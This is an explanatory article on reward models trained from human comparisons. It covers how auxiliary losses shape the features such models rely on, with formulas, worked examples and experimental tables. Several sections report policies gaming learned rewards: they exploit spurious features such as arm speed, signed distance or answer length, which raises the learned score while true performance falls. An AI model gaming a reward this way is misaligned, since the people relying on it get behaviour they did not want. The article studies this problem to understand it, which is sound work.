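# How auxiliary training objectives change what a learned reward encodes

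## Learning a reward from comparisons, and adding a second objective

A reward model is a neural network that gives a behaviour or a text a score meant to match human preference. Developers mainly use it in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a program called the policy so that the actions it chooses earn more reward. In a board game, the rules supply the reward. Nobody has managed to write such rules for most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot, so developers show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers.

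Developers often train the same network on a second task, called an auxiliary objective or auxiliary loss, such as predicting the next state of the environment, reconstructing the input, telling related states apart, or continuing a text. This task doesn't involve preferences, but it changes the internal features that the network computes. Since the reward is a function of those features, the second task can change what the reward depends on, even if developers didn't intend to change the reward.

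### How comparisons become a score

The deep-learning form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. Their motivating examples were cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where success is easy to recognise but hard to define as a function of a robot's sensor readings. A rater watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the same problem in language, where text generation is a decision process without a reward because nothing in it corresponds to winning a game.

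To turn choices into scores, researchers mostly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden score r, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. For a clip, r is the sum of the scores of its single steps. The preference loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

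L_pref = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0. The difference is 1, so the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to a person preferring A. The loss is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. If further training widens the gap to 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss when the person prefers A drops to 0.05. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and losses as 2 and 1, because both depend only on the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes reward training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

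Any feature that separates preferred from rejected items will lower this loss, whether or not it is the reason for the preference. Each comparison's gradient with respect to the scores has size 1 − P, where P is the probability given to the right choice. In the example, this is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Once a convenient feature ranks most pairs correctly, the loss therefore does little to make the model learn a better one. The labels also have faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, points out that a labeller may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer.

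### Encoder, reward head and policy

A reward model can be divided into an encoder and a reward head. The encoder turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features. The head turns the features into a score, often by a single weighted sum, r(x) = w·φ(x) + b. In the standard design for language, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the encoder is a whole language model and the head is one linear layer on its internal state at the last token of the text. For a simulated robot, the encoder may be only a couple of small layers. A linear head can only weight the encoder's features, so if φ(x) contains no information about whether an answer is true, no choice of w will make the score depend on truth.

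Policy training then treats the score as if it were the real reward. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once: the policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, raters compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on all comparisons so far. They found that fresh comparisons kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward. Developers of language models usually add a brake of a different kind. The policy maximises

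E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy, starting model),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started as. A larger β holds it closer. A simpler procedure, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

### The combined loss, and why people add it

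With an auxiliary loss, the quantity that training minimises becomes

L = L_pref + λ · L_aux,

where the weight λ sets how much the second task counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary reward modelling. An early language example, which Lambert recounts, is the work of Cobbe and colleagues (2021) on grade-school mathematics: they trained a network to label solutions correct or incorrect while it kept its original task of predicting the next token. (Their labels marked correctness, not preference.) The practice did not become the default. The boundary of the category is a little blurred. The objective in *VRM* (2026), for instance, subtracts from the preference likelihood some penalties that hold hidden variables near a fixed distribution, which constrains the encoder without setting it a separate prediction task.

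The usual argument for a second loss is that labels are scarce and unlabelled data is plentiful. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the rest had no use in training the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of every size they tried barely improved on chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger sets help, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as judge in place of people. The largest true improvement achievable through optimization grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The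 500-fold increase in data across that range raises this square root by about 40%. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth is slow on either curve.

Unlabelled data might teach the encoder features that it could never learn from a few thousand comparisons. But an auxiliary loss selects features that are useful for its own task, which contains no information about what people prefer. It may therefore preserve the feature that matters for preferences, discard it, or preserve a misleading one alongside it.

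The effect of the second objective depends heavily on when it is used in training. One approach trains the encoder on the auxiliary loss alone, then freezes its weights and uses the comparisons to train only the reward head. The head can use only the features the encoder already computes, so more comparisons cannot recover a feature the encoder discarded. The head can still learn to give a misleading feature zero weight, provided the comparisons include pairs that show it is misleading.

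The other arrangement trains the encoder on both losses together. Each update follows the gradient of L_pref + λL_aux, so the encoder can learn a feature from the preference labels that the auxiliary task neglects, but it can just as easily learn a shortcut. Results for frozen encoders therefore do not carry over to joint training, or vice versa. Language reward models usually fall between these two arrangements. Aouad and colleagues, for example, started from pretrained language models and then updated every weight on the preference loss alone, so next-token prediction shaped the initial features but did not constrain how they changed afterwards.

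### Right features and wrong ones

A causal feature is a property of the behaviour on which the true reward depends. A spurious feature correlates with the true reward in the training data but does not determine it. The standard example is a car with a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that giving more information to a network that copies an expert's actions can make it perform worse. In the example as described in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the lamp is on, though the lamp is an effect of braking. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, apply the example to rewards. A reward model trained on recordings of good driving may give a high score to braking with the lamp lit,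 even though the drivers were braking for something on the road, and such recordings would not reveal the mistake.

Causal confusion is a model's reliance on spurious features in place of causal ones. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it "reward confusion" when it happens in reward learning. The problem remains open in imitation learning, where it got its name. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each known case there has needed either its own fix or expensive queries to an expert, and that some researchers attribute the problem to a shift in the data rather than to causal confusion.

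Reward misidentification is defined by results, whereas causal confusion concerns mechanism. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) defines it as learning a reward that has low test error but leads a policy trained on it to perform poorly by the true reward. The paper documents this in three robot tasks. Causal confusion is a common cause of misidentification, but either can occur without the other. Relying on a wrong feature does no harm if that feature stays correlated with the right one in the states the policy visits. A reward can also be misidentified because it combines the right features wrongly.

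Over-optimization adds the dimension of effort: further training against a learned reward raises its score while true quality stalls or falls. Measuring this with human judges is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for the true one and labelled the data for smaller reward models. They then optimized against the small models and tracked the gold score. For best-of-n sampling it followed

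R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL,

which climbs to a peak at d = α/2β and then declines. The decline is informative. If a learned score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on it would waste effort on the noise and true quality would rise more slowly than predicted, but it would never fall. Something else must have been at work. A spurious feature that the policy can inflate at the expense of quality would produce such a curve, though the curve by itself cannot identify the cause. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual account: strong optimization pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and there superficial correlates of quality dominate the score.

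*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the score largely through longer answers, while training against a 72-billion-parameter model kept lengths much more stable. We can reasonably infer from the policy's behavior that the smaller model's reward depends on length.

### Ways to find out what a reward encodes

Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. High accuracy can show that the model has learned something that predicts preferences, but not which features it uses, because a spurious feature works just as well on test pairs drawn from the same source as the training pairs. Accuracy is also only loosely related to the quality of the resulting policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites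 several observations that more accurate reward models do not necessarily yield stronger language models. For reward models that write out a judgement, *R-Align* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.37 on one benchmark, but the accuracies there all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range would weaken almost any correlation. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), counting only harmful errors usually strengthens the correlation, though it can still be weak. However, Gao and colleagues found weak support for their suspicion that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization.

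Saliency maps mark the parts of an input to which the score is most sensitive, using either the gradient of the score or the effect of blurring one region at a time. They suggest which features a reward may use, but they do not establish that it uses them. Michaud and colleagues trained reward models on the true rewards of Atari games, rather than on preferences, and in the submarine game Seaquest the most salient region was the score display. Removing the display made the predictions much noisier, which supported what the map suggested. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined the popular belief that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, as that belief would predict, but the saliency did not follow when the researchers moved the tunnel. Of 46 claims they collected from papers using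 such maps, 3 came with any further experimental evidence.

We can get that further evidence by changing one feature, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the score changes. This can show that a reward depends on the feature, but not how that dependence will affect a policy. In a small grid world where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, Michaud and colleagues suspected that their learned reward depended only on whether a goal was visible. When they deleted the goal, the score rose to nearly 1, although it should have been 0. When they added a second goal, an agent standing on the first scored nearly 0 instead of 1. Despite these errors, policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one. Edits intended to change one property can also alter others, as Atrey and colleagues discuss.

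When the true reward is known, one can directly measure how far the learned reward is from it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first removes "shaping" from both rewards. Shaping terms have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are successive states, γ is the discount on future reward and Φ is any function of the state. They change the reward values but not which policy is best. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two remaining rewards over a chosen set of transitions and returns √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that agree up to scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposites. A small distance limits how much true reward a policy that is optimal for the learned reward can lose, provided the chosen transitions cover the places where the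 optimal policies go. EPIC does not identify which feature the learned reward gets wrong, and the choice of transitions can change which of two learned rewards appears closer to the true one. Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from noise-free preferences when measured on the reward-learning data, but further from it when measured on the states that the policy reached.

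The most direct test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it and score that policy by the true reward, or by a gold reward where the true one is unknown. This shows what the reward leads to in that environment, but not why. Gleave and colleagues explain that the test can also mislead, because a sound reward looks bad if the reinforcement learning fails, and a bad reward looks sound if its errors don't affect what the policy does. For example, if someone prefers A to B to C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent chooses A under either ranking, and the error shows only when A is unavailable. Tien and colleagues guard against the first mistake by checking whether the learned reward scores the poor policy trained on it above a policy trained on the true reward. If it does, the optimization worked and the reward is at fault.

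## Which features each kind of auxiliary loss keeps

Researchers have invented a great many auxiliary losses, but most follow one pattern, which *Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) writes as a general formula. Take a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. Choose one part of it as the source and another as the target, then train the encoder φ and a small predictor h to minimise

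L_aux = d(h(φ(source)), target),

where d measures the error. When the target includes states, a slowly updated copy of the encoder usually turns those into features as well. Only information that helps to predict the target lowers this loss. The encoder must keep some such information and may drop the rest, though it need not, since an encoder with room to spare can carry useless features at no cost.

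### The main families and their formulas

Write s_t for the state at time t, u_t for the action taken there, and s_{t+1} for the state that follows. An inverse dynamics loss trains the network to infer which action led from one state to the next:

L_inv = −log q(u_t | φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1})),

where q is the probability that the network gives to the action actually taken. The encoder must keep some visible trace of each action. It may drop everything the agent does not affect, and if two things both reveal the action, it needs only one of them. In the driving example, the dashboard lamp is a perfect trace of braking, whereas the obstacle ahead is outside the driver's control, so this loss could preserve the spurious feature and discard the causal one.

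A forward dynamics loss predicts the next state from the current state and action. If the target is the next state's features,

L_fwd = ‖h(φ(s_t), u_t) − φ̄(s_{t+1})‖²,

where φ̄ is the slowly updated copy of the encoder. This version is known as latent prediction, and the models that use it as joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. An encoder that outputs one constant for every state satisfies the formula perfectly, which is what happened in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) in a toy world with a single moving dot. Most versions therefore add a term that penalises features for being too alike across inputs. The encoder must then keep something that varies between inputs and is easy to predict, and it may drop whatever it cannot predict. If the target is the raw next image instead, the constant solution disappears, but the encoder has to help predict every pixel, including the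 irrelevant ones.

A temporal distance loss asks how far apart two frames of the same video are. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018) sorts the gap into six intervals (0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 and 21–200) and trains a classifier c on the features of frames v and w:

L_time = −Σ_k y_k log ŷ_k, with ŷ = c(φ(v), φ(w)),

where y_k is 1 for the correct interval and 0 for the others. The encoder must keep something that changes steadily as time passes. It may drop whatever stays fixed throughout a video or fluctuates without a trend. Progress through a task would qualify as a steady change, but so would a clock in the corner of the screen.

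Contrastive losses train the encoder to recognise which items belong together. The usual one is InfoNCE, which Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, write as

L_NCE = −log [ exp(φ(s)·φ(s⁺)/τ) / ( exp(φ(s)·φ(s⁺)/τ) + Σ_i exp(φ(s)·φ(s_i⁻)/τ) ) ].

In a contrastive loss, s and its "positive" s⁺ are two altered copies of one item, or two nearby moments of one episode. The "negatives" s_i⁻ are other items, and the temperature τ sets how much the hardest negatives count. The choice of pairs largely determines which features the encoder keeps, because the encoder must keep enough to pick the positive out from among the negatives. It may drop features that differ between s and s⁺, because they make the positive harder to identify, and features that s shares with the negatives, because they don't help tell the positive apart.

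A reconstruction loss, finally, has a decoder D rebuild the input from its features:

L_rec = ‖s − D(φ(s))‖².

An encoder trained to reconstruct its input must keep everything if its capacity is unlimited. Designers usually limit capacity, either by using a small number of features or by explicitly penalizing information (an information bottleneck), and the encoder then keeps the features that reduce the error most. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) points out that features with little effect on reconstruction get lost even when they are the useful ones. For example, omitting a traffic light that covers a few pixels barely increases the error.

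### A worked example with two features

An encoder usually keeps both the causal and the spurious feature, although the descriptions above treat each feature as either kept or dropped. It represents one more strongly than the other, and this difference affects the reward. Suppose that a causal feature x and a spurious feature z are equal for every item in the training data. An encoder trained with an auxiliary loss and then frozen outputs (a·x, b·z), where a and b are the strengths with which it represents x and z. The reward head computes r = w₁ax + w₂bz, and both weights, w₁ and w₂, start at zero.

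Each comparison moves w₁ in proportion to aΔx and w₂ in proportion to bΔz, where Δ is the difference between the preferred and the rejected item. Since Δx = Δz in every pair, the weights stay in the ratio a to b throughout training. Each weight then multiplies a feature that already carries the same factor, which squares it. If we scale the reward so that good behaviour (x = 1, z = 1) scores 1, the result is

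r = (a²x + b²z) / (a² + b²).

A policy that ignores the real goal altogether, with x = 0, beats good behaviour once z exceeds 1 + a²/b².

| Strength of x (a) | Strength of z (b) | Learned reward | z at which x = 0 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1x + 0.9z | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5x + 0.5z | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9x + 0.1z | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | z | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x | never |

All five rewards have the same test accuracy because, on any test pair drawn from the same source, x equals z and every formula in the table reduces to r = x.

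Weakening the spurious feature delays exploitation but does not always prevent it. The threshold in the third row is nine times as high as in the first. That increase prevents exploitation entirely in an environment where z cannot exceed 5, but only delays it where a policy can raise z indefinitely. An encoder that looks safe under light optimization can therefore fail under heavy optimization.

In the fourth row, the frozen encoder has discarded the causal feature x, so no later comparisons can make the reward depend on it. If a is small but nonzero, the reward can still learn to depend on x, but slowly. The part of the score that comes from x changes at a rate proportional to a², so at the same learning rate, a = 0.1 needs about a hundred times as many steps as a = 1. Joint training loosens this constraint because the preference loss can then raise a.

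The example depends on x and z never separating in the training data. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studied cases where they do, using datasets with a "core" feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a less reliable "shortcut" that was scaled up just as b scales z. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units created a bias towards the shortcut, and deeper networks were more biased. When the shortcut was amplified 64-fold, a network could rely on it over the core feature even though it was right only 85% of the time. So comparisons that separate x from z should largely correct a linear head on a frozen encoder, but they may do less for a deep encoder that trains jointly.

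*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) offers a theory of why networks favour strong features. In the linear networks it analyses, the remaining error on feature i after training time t shrinks as exp(−ηλ_i t), where η is the learning rate and λ_i is larger for features that dominate the data. In the two-feature example, a² and b² correspond to λ once the data separate x from z. Lim and colleagues also prove that a shortcut can keep a large influence after training has converged. This is compatible with the nearly unbiased linear models above, because Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance that an optimal classifier for the training data would have. In Lim and colleagues' setting, the optimal fit also relies on the shortcut, because most of the examples contain it. A handful of corrective comparisons among thousands of ordinary ones may therefore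 change little.

### Features the agent cannot control or predict

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, asked which losses are guaranteed to keep what a policy needs. They worked with mutual information, I(X; Y), the drop in uncertainty about X when one learns Y. Writing φ_t for the features at time t, they compared

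- forward: I(φ_{t+1}; φ_t, u_t)
- state-only: I(φ_{t+k}; φ_t)
- inverse: I(u_t; φ_{t+k} | φ_t)

Rakelly and colleagues assumed unlimited data, perfect optimization, and rewards that depend only on the state. Under these conditions, features that maximise the forward objective are sufficient for the best policy under any such reward, because features that predict all future states also predict all future rewards. The other two objectives do not guarantee this. For each, their paper gives a tiny environment in which an encoder maximises the objective while merging two states that require different actions, and the resulting policy earns half the possible reward.

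They then tested the argument in a video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 random transitions, froze them, and tried to decode object positions from their features. The inverse encoder's features predicted the fruit's position poorly, as expected, because the player does not control the fruit. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that must be open to catch anything. A single action sets the gripper, so its current state does not help predict its future state unless the action is known. The state-only encoder's features predicted whether the gripper was open about as well as chance. Policies trained on these features did worse in the corresponding games, and worse still with random coloured circles in the background.

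A policy and a reward model need slightly different features. Rakelly and colleagues show that adding a reward-prediction term does not fix the inverse objective for control, because the features can still merge two states that have the same immediate reward but require different actions. That merger would not harm a reward model, since both states should get the same score. Forward features, meanwhile, may omit pure noise without harming a policy, since no action could make use of it, but a reward head trained on those features would mis-score any state whose reward depended on that noise.

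Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested something close to this last case. The inputs were images of 12 by 12 pixels, with a predictable moving pattern and a small corner patch that showed one bit. The agent's action either toggled the bit or had no effect on it, in which case the bit changed at random, and the bit either determined the reward or was irrelevant. Pendharkar trained identical encoders on different losses and then measured how well a linear classifier could read the bit from the frozen features, with 0.5 being chance:

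| Training loss | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction, given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction with an inverse dynamics head | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction with reward labels | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

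The last column is the one Pendharkar emphasises. An unpredictable bit that decides the reward disappears under every predictive loss that has no access to reward. The features had not collapsed, since they still described the background in detail, and enlarging the encoder's output from 16 to 1,024 dimensions barely helped. (The 0.67 figures come from one training run that succeeded and others that stayed near chance.)

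In the third row, the action toggles a bit, which makes the bit perfectly predictable once the action is known. By Rakelly and colleagues' theory, a forward loss should therefore keep it. The trained encoder dropped it, presumably because the background already contained plenty that was easy to predict. The theory's guarantee applies to the best possible encoder, which may not be the one that training finds.

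With reward labels on 2% of the 20,000 training transitions, about 400, accuracy on the uncontrollable bit rose to 0.77, and with 5% it reached 1.00. This favours joint training over freezing, although the labels were true rewards, each of which carries more information than a comparison. The images were also tiny and synthetic, and Pendharkar makes no claim about how often such features occur in natural data.

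Inverse dynamics on its own lost the uncontrollable bit (0.52) when the actions were random. When the actions came from a policy that usually responded correctly to the bit, it kept the bit perfectly, because the bit now helped to predict the action. The features an inverse loss preserves therefore depend on the policy that collected the data, and training on recordings of a competent agent may preserve causal features that training on random behaviour would lose.

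*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves that, for certain control-based objectives and under assumptions about how minimal the features and policies are, the learned features leave out anything that neither responds to the agent nor affects the parts of the world that do. Such a loss would usefully leave out clouds drifting past a window, but it would also leave out a traffic light's colour, because the agent can't control the colour and the colour doesn't change how a car moves.

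### Backgrounds that stay the same

Besides losing unpredictable features, latent prediction can fail when background noise is predictable. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) reports experiments with a dot moving over a noisy background. All the losses produced features that revealed the dot's location when the noise changed in every frame, but latent prediction failed when the noise stayed fixed. Reconstruction still worked with moderate levels of fixed noise. Inverse dynamics worked at every level, though a test with three dots confirmed that it captured only the agent.

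A background that stays fixed within each episode but differs between episodes is an ideal feature for a latent-prediction loss. It is trivial to predict, and its variation between episodes satisfies the term that prevents collapse. *H-JEPA* (2026) argues that the loss actively favours such features, and adds an inverse dynamics term for this reason. Its analysis treats a predictable moving distraction, such as a clock or a fan, as equivalent to a static background.

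*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) measured the effect in robot manipulation models by computing what share of the variation in their features occurs over time within a clip rather than between clips. In a baseline model trained to match a slowly updated copy of its own encoder, this share fell quickly during training. The features remained diverse overall, but they increasingly described the scene instead of what was happening in it. A reward model built on them could easily learn which kitchen a clip came from but miss whether the robot spilled anything.

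Contrastive losses have the same problem when the negatives come from other episodes. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) reports that in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, features trained to match moments of the same game mostly encoded the layout of the walls. The walls alone identify the game, so the encoder need not represent progress towards the solution. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports equivalent failures in simulated and experimental recordings. Drawing the negatives from the same trajectory removed the shortcut, because the positive and the negatives then share a background and the encoder cannot use it to tell them apart.

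Robinson and colleagues had already proved a general form of this. In an idealised setting with very many negatives, every encoder that minimises InfoNCE suppresses any set of features that all the positives and negatives share. The remedy can therefore also remove features that the reward depends on. For example, if the reward depends on which object a robot was told to fetch, and the object stays the same for a whole episode, negatives from the same episode would remove that causal feature as thoroughly as they remove the wallpaper.

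They also found that, in the same setting, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it suppresses or distinguishes any given feature. So we cannot work out a or b in the two-feature example from the loss value alone, and choosing the encoder with the lowest contrastive loss does not ensure that it keeps a particular feature. To check this, they trained 33 encoders with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at colour and worse at shape and texture. Harder negatives or a lower temperature improved shape and texture but worsened colour. Changing how training perturbs the features reduced this trade-off.

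### Reconstruction and large distractions

In Pendharkar's experiment reconstruction kept everything, but the encoder had 128 dimensions for an image of 144 pixels. Where room is scarce, size matters. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved the case of linear encoders exactly. Their data contain k useful components and some irrelevant ones, and the encoder has room for k. Training uses altered copies of the data, and α measures how strongly the alterations scramble the irrelevant components. With no other alterations and unlimited data, their condition for reconstruction to ignore the irrelevant components simplifies to

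α² > (largest irrelevant variance / smallest useful variance) − 1.

Reconstruction requires α² to exceed 8 if the irrelevant variance is nine times the useful variance, but it works even when α is zero if the irrelevant variance is the smaller of the two. Joint-embedding losses, which make the features of two altered copies of an item agree, require only that α be above zero in this simplified case. More unlabeled data does not remove either requirement, whereas a supervised model with enough labeled data learns to ignore the irrelevant components on its own.

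Trained networks behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Van Assel and colleagues corrupted photographs with blur, noise and pixelation, then tested how well a linear classifier could use the networks' features. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, a reconstruction-based network lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, while two joint-embedding networks lost 10.5% and 12.4%. The joint-embedding advantage depends on knowing which features to alter during training, because random recolouring, for example, would train an encoder to ignore the colour of a traffic light.

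Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison in simulated robot control in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models*, replacing reconstruction with a contrastive loss in an otherwise identical model. Both versions did well on clean images. With moving backgrounds, camera motion and colour changes together, the average return over six tasks after 500,000 steps was 480 for the contrastive version and 147 for reconstruction. They attribute the gap to reconstruction wasting capacity on the background, which fits the theory, but they compared returns and did not decode the features. The negatives in the contrastive loss also include other moments of the same episode, which share much of the background, so the choice of negatives may account for some of the gap.

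### What helps a policy in practice

Studies measure policy performance more often than they measure features, but performance results are harder to interpret. In *Loss is its own Reward*, an early study on six Atari games, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) pre-trained policies with several of these losses and found no consistent ranking. Pre-training by reconstruction with a variational autoencoder cut the final return to 51% of the baseline in Beam Rider but raised it to 107% in Space Invaders. Pre-training to spot out-of-place frames, a form of dynamics prediction, gave 105% in Q*bert and 37% in Breakout.

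*Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* replaced hand-picked losses with an evolutionary search over 7.5 × 10²⁰ candidates and compared the average scores of losses with and without each common ingredient. When the inputs were vectors of positions and velocities, predicting the action lowered the average score in all three tasks, by 32 to 109 points on a scale where a perfect episode earns about 1,000. (The paper calls this "action inference" and uses "inverse dynamics" for predicting the earlier state.) Predicting the reward lowered the score by 11 to 114 points. With images as input, predicting the action and predicting the reward both had mixed effects. Reconstructing a state's own features helped in all three image tasks, significantly in two, but hurt in all three vector tasks. Predicting the next state was the most dependable ingredient, helping in five of the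 six tasks, though significantly in only three.

These averages fit the idea that a loss helps when the input hides something the policy needs and can hurt when the input already lists the relevant quantities. They don't establish it, because the search trained each candidate only once, the losses that shared an ingredient differed in many other ways, and nobody checked which features the encoders had kept. The best loss from the image tasks predicts two rewards along with two later states, so an ingredient that hurts on average in some tasks can still be part of a good combination.

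## Three robot tasks with no auxiliary loss

A reward model trained on comparisons alone is the natural baseline for any auxiliary loss, because the preference loss must then shape the encoder as well as the reward head. Tien and colleagues studied such models in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot carries food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a programmed reward, which served as the true one. For Reacher it is

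r = −‖fingertip − target‖ − ‖torques‖².

The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it at six levels of noise, replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to label every pair among 324 recordings, which gave 52,326 comparisons. Each recording appears in 323 pairs, so the comparisons cover only 324 examples of behaviour. The reward model had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Its input was a list of positions, forces and similar quantities, including everything needed to calculate the true reward. They then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps and compared it with one trained on the true reward, averaging over three runs.

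| Task and test accuracy | Policy trained on | Learned score | True score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding, 97.6% | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching, 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

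In every task, the learned reward scores the worse policy higher, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain the failures. The test accuracies come from 1,770 comparisons among 60 new recordings, which rules out simple overfitting to the training recordings.

### How each reward went wrong

In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it. The learned reward had correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of an arm that reached the target. But in the training data, states with high reward also had slightly higher angular velocity, and saliency maps showed that the learned reward rose slightly with velocity. This did little harm on the recordings, where speeds were moderate. The policy could spin the arm so much faster that the small bonus for speed outweighed what it lost by missing the target. This resembles the two-feature example in the previous section, with almost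 no limit on how far the policy can raise the spurious feature. The learned reward also mistakenly rose with one component of the distance to the target and with one of the two torques.

The Feeding error involved a causal feature. The true reward depends on the absolute value of d, the signed distance between spoon and mouth along one axis. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where d has one sign, so a reward that rises with d ranks them well. The learned reward kept rising after the spoon passed the mouth, when a correct reward would begin to fall, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

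In Itch Scratching, the learned reward had both kinds of error. It again used a signed distance, and gave positive weight to the commands for the last two joints of the arm. The robot held the tool near the itch and turned the end of its arm in circles.

### What changed when the inputs and labels changed

Tien and colleagues next removed distractor features, which are inputs that the true reward does not depend on. In Reacher, these included the joint angles and angular velocities. The policy improved almost linearly as they removed more of them, which supports what the saliency maps suggested. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the main error was in a feature that the reward needed. An auxiliary loss that filtered out every irrelevant feature might therefore fix the learned reward in Reacher but not in Feeding.

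Hiding causal features did more damage. When the researchers hid the food from the reward model in Feeding, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it could not observe the food, so the reward model needed this information more than the policy did. A reward head on a frozen encoder that had discarded the food would lack the same information.

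They also imitated four kinds of imperfect labeller:

- one who chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities
- one who gives less weight to earlier steps
- one who skips pairs in which both recordings are bad
- one who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time

Reward models trained with random choice or skipping had test accuracy at least as high as those trained with perfect labels, but led to far worse policies. Random choice changed fewer than 3% of the labels. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

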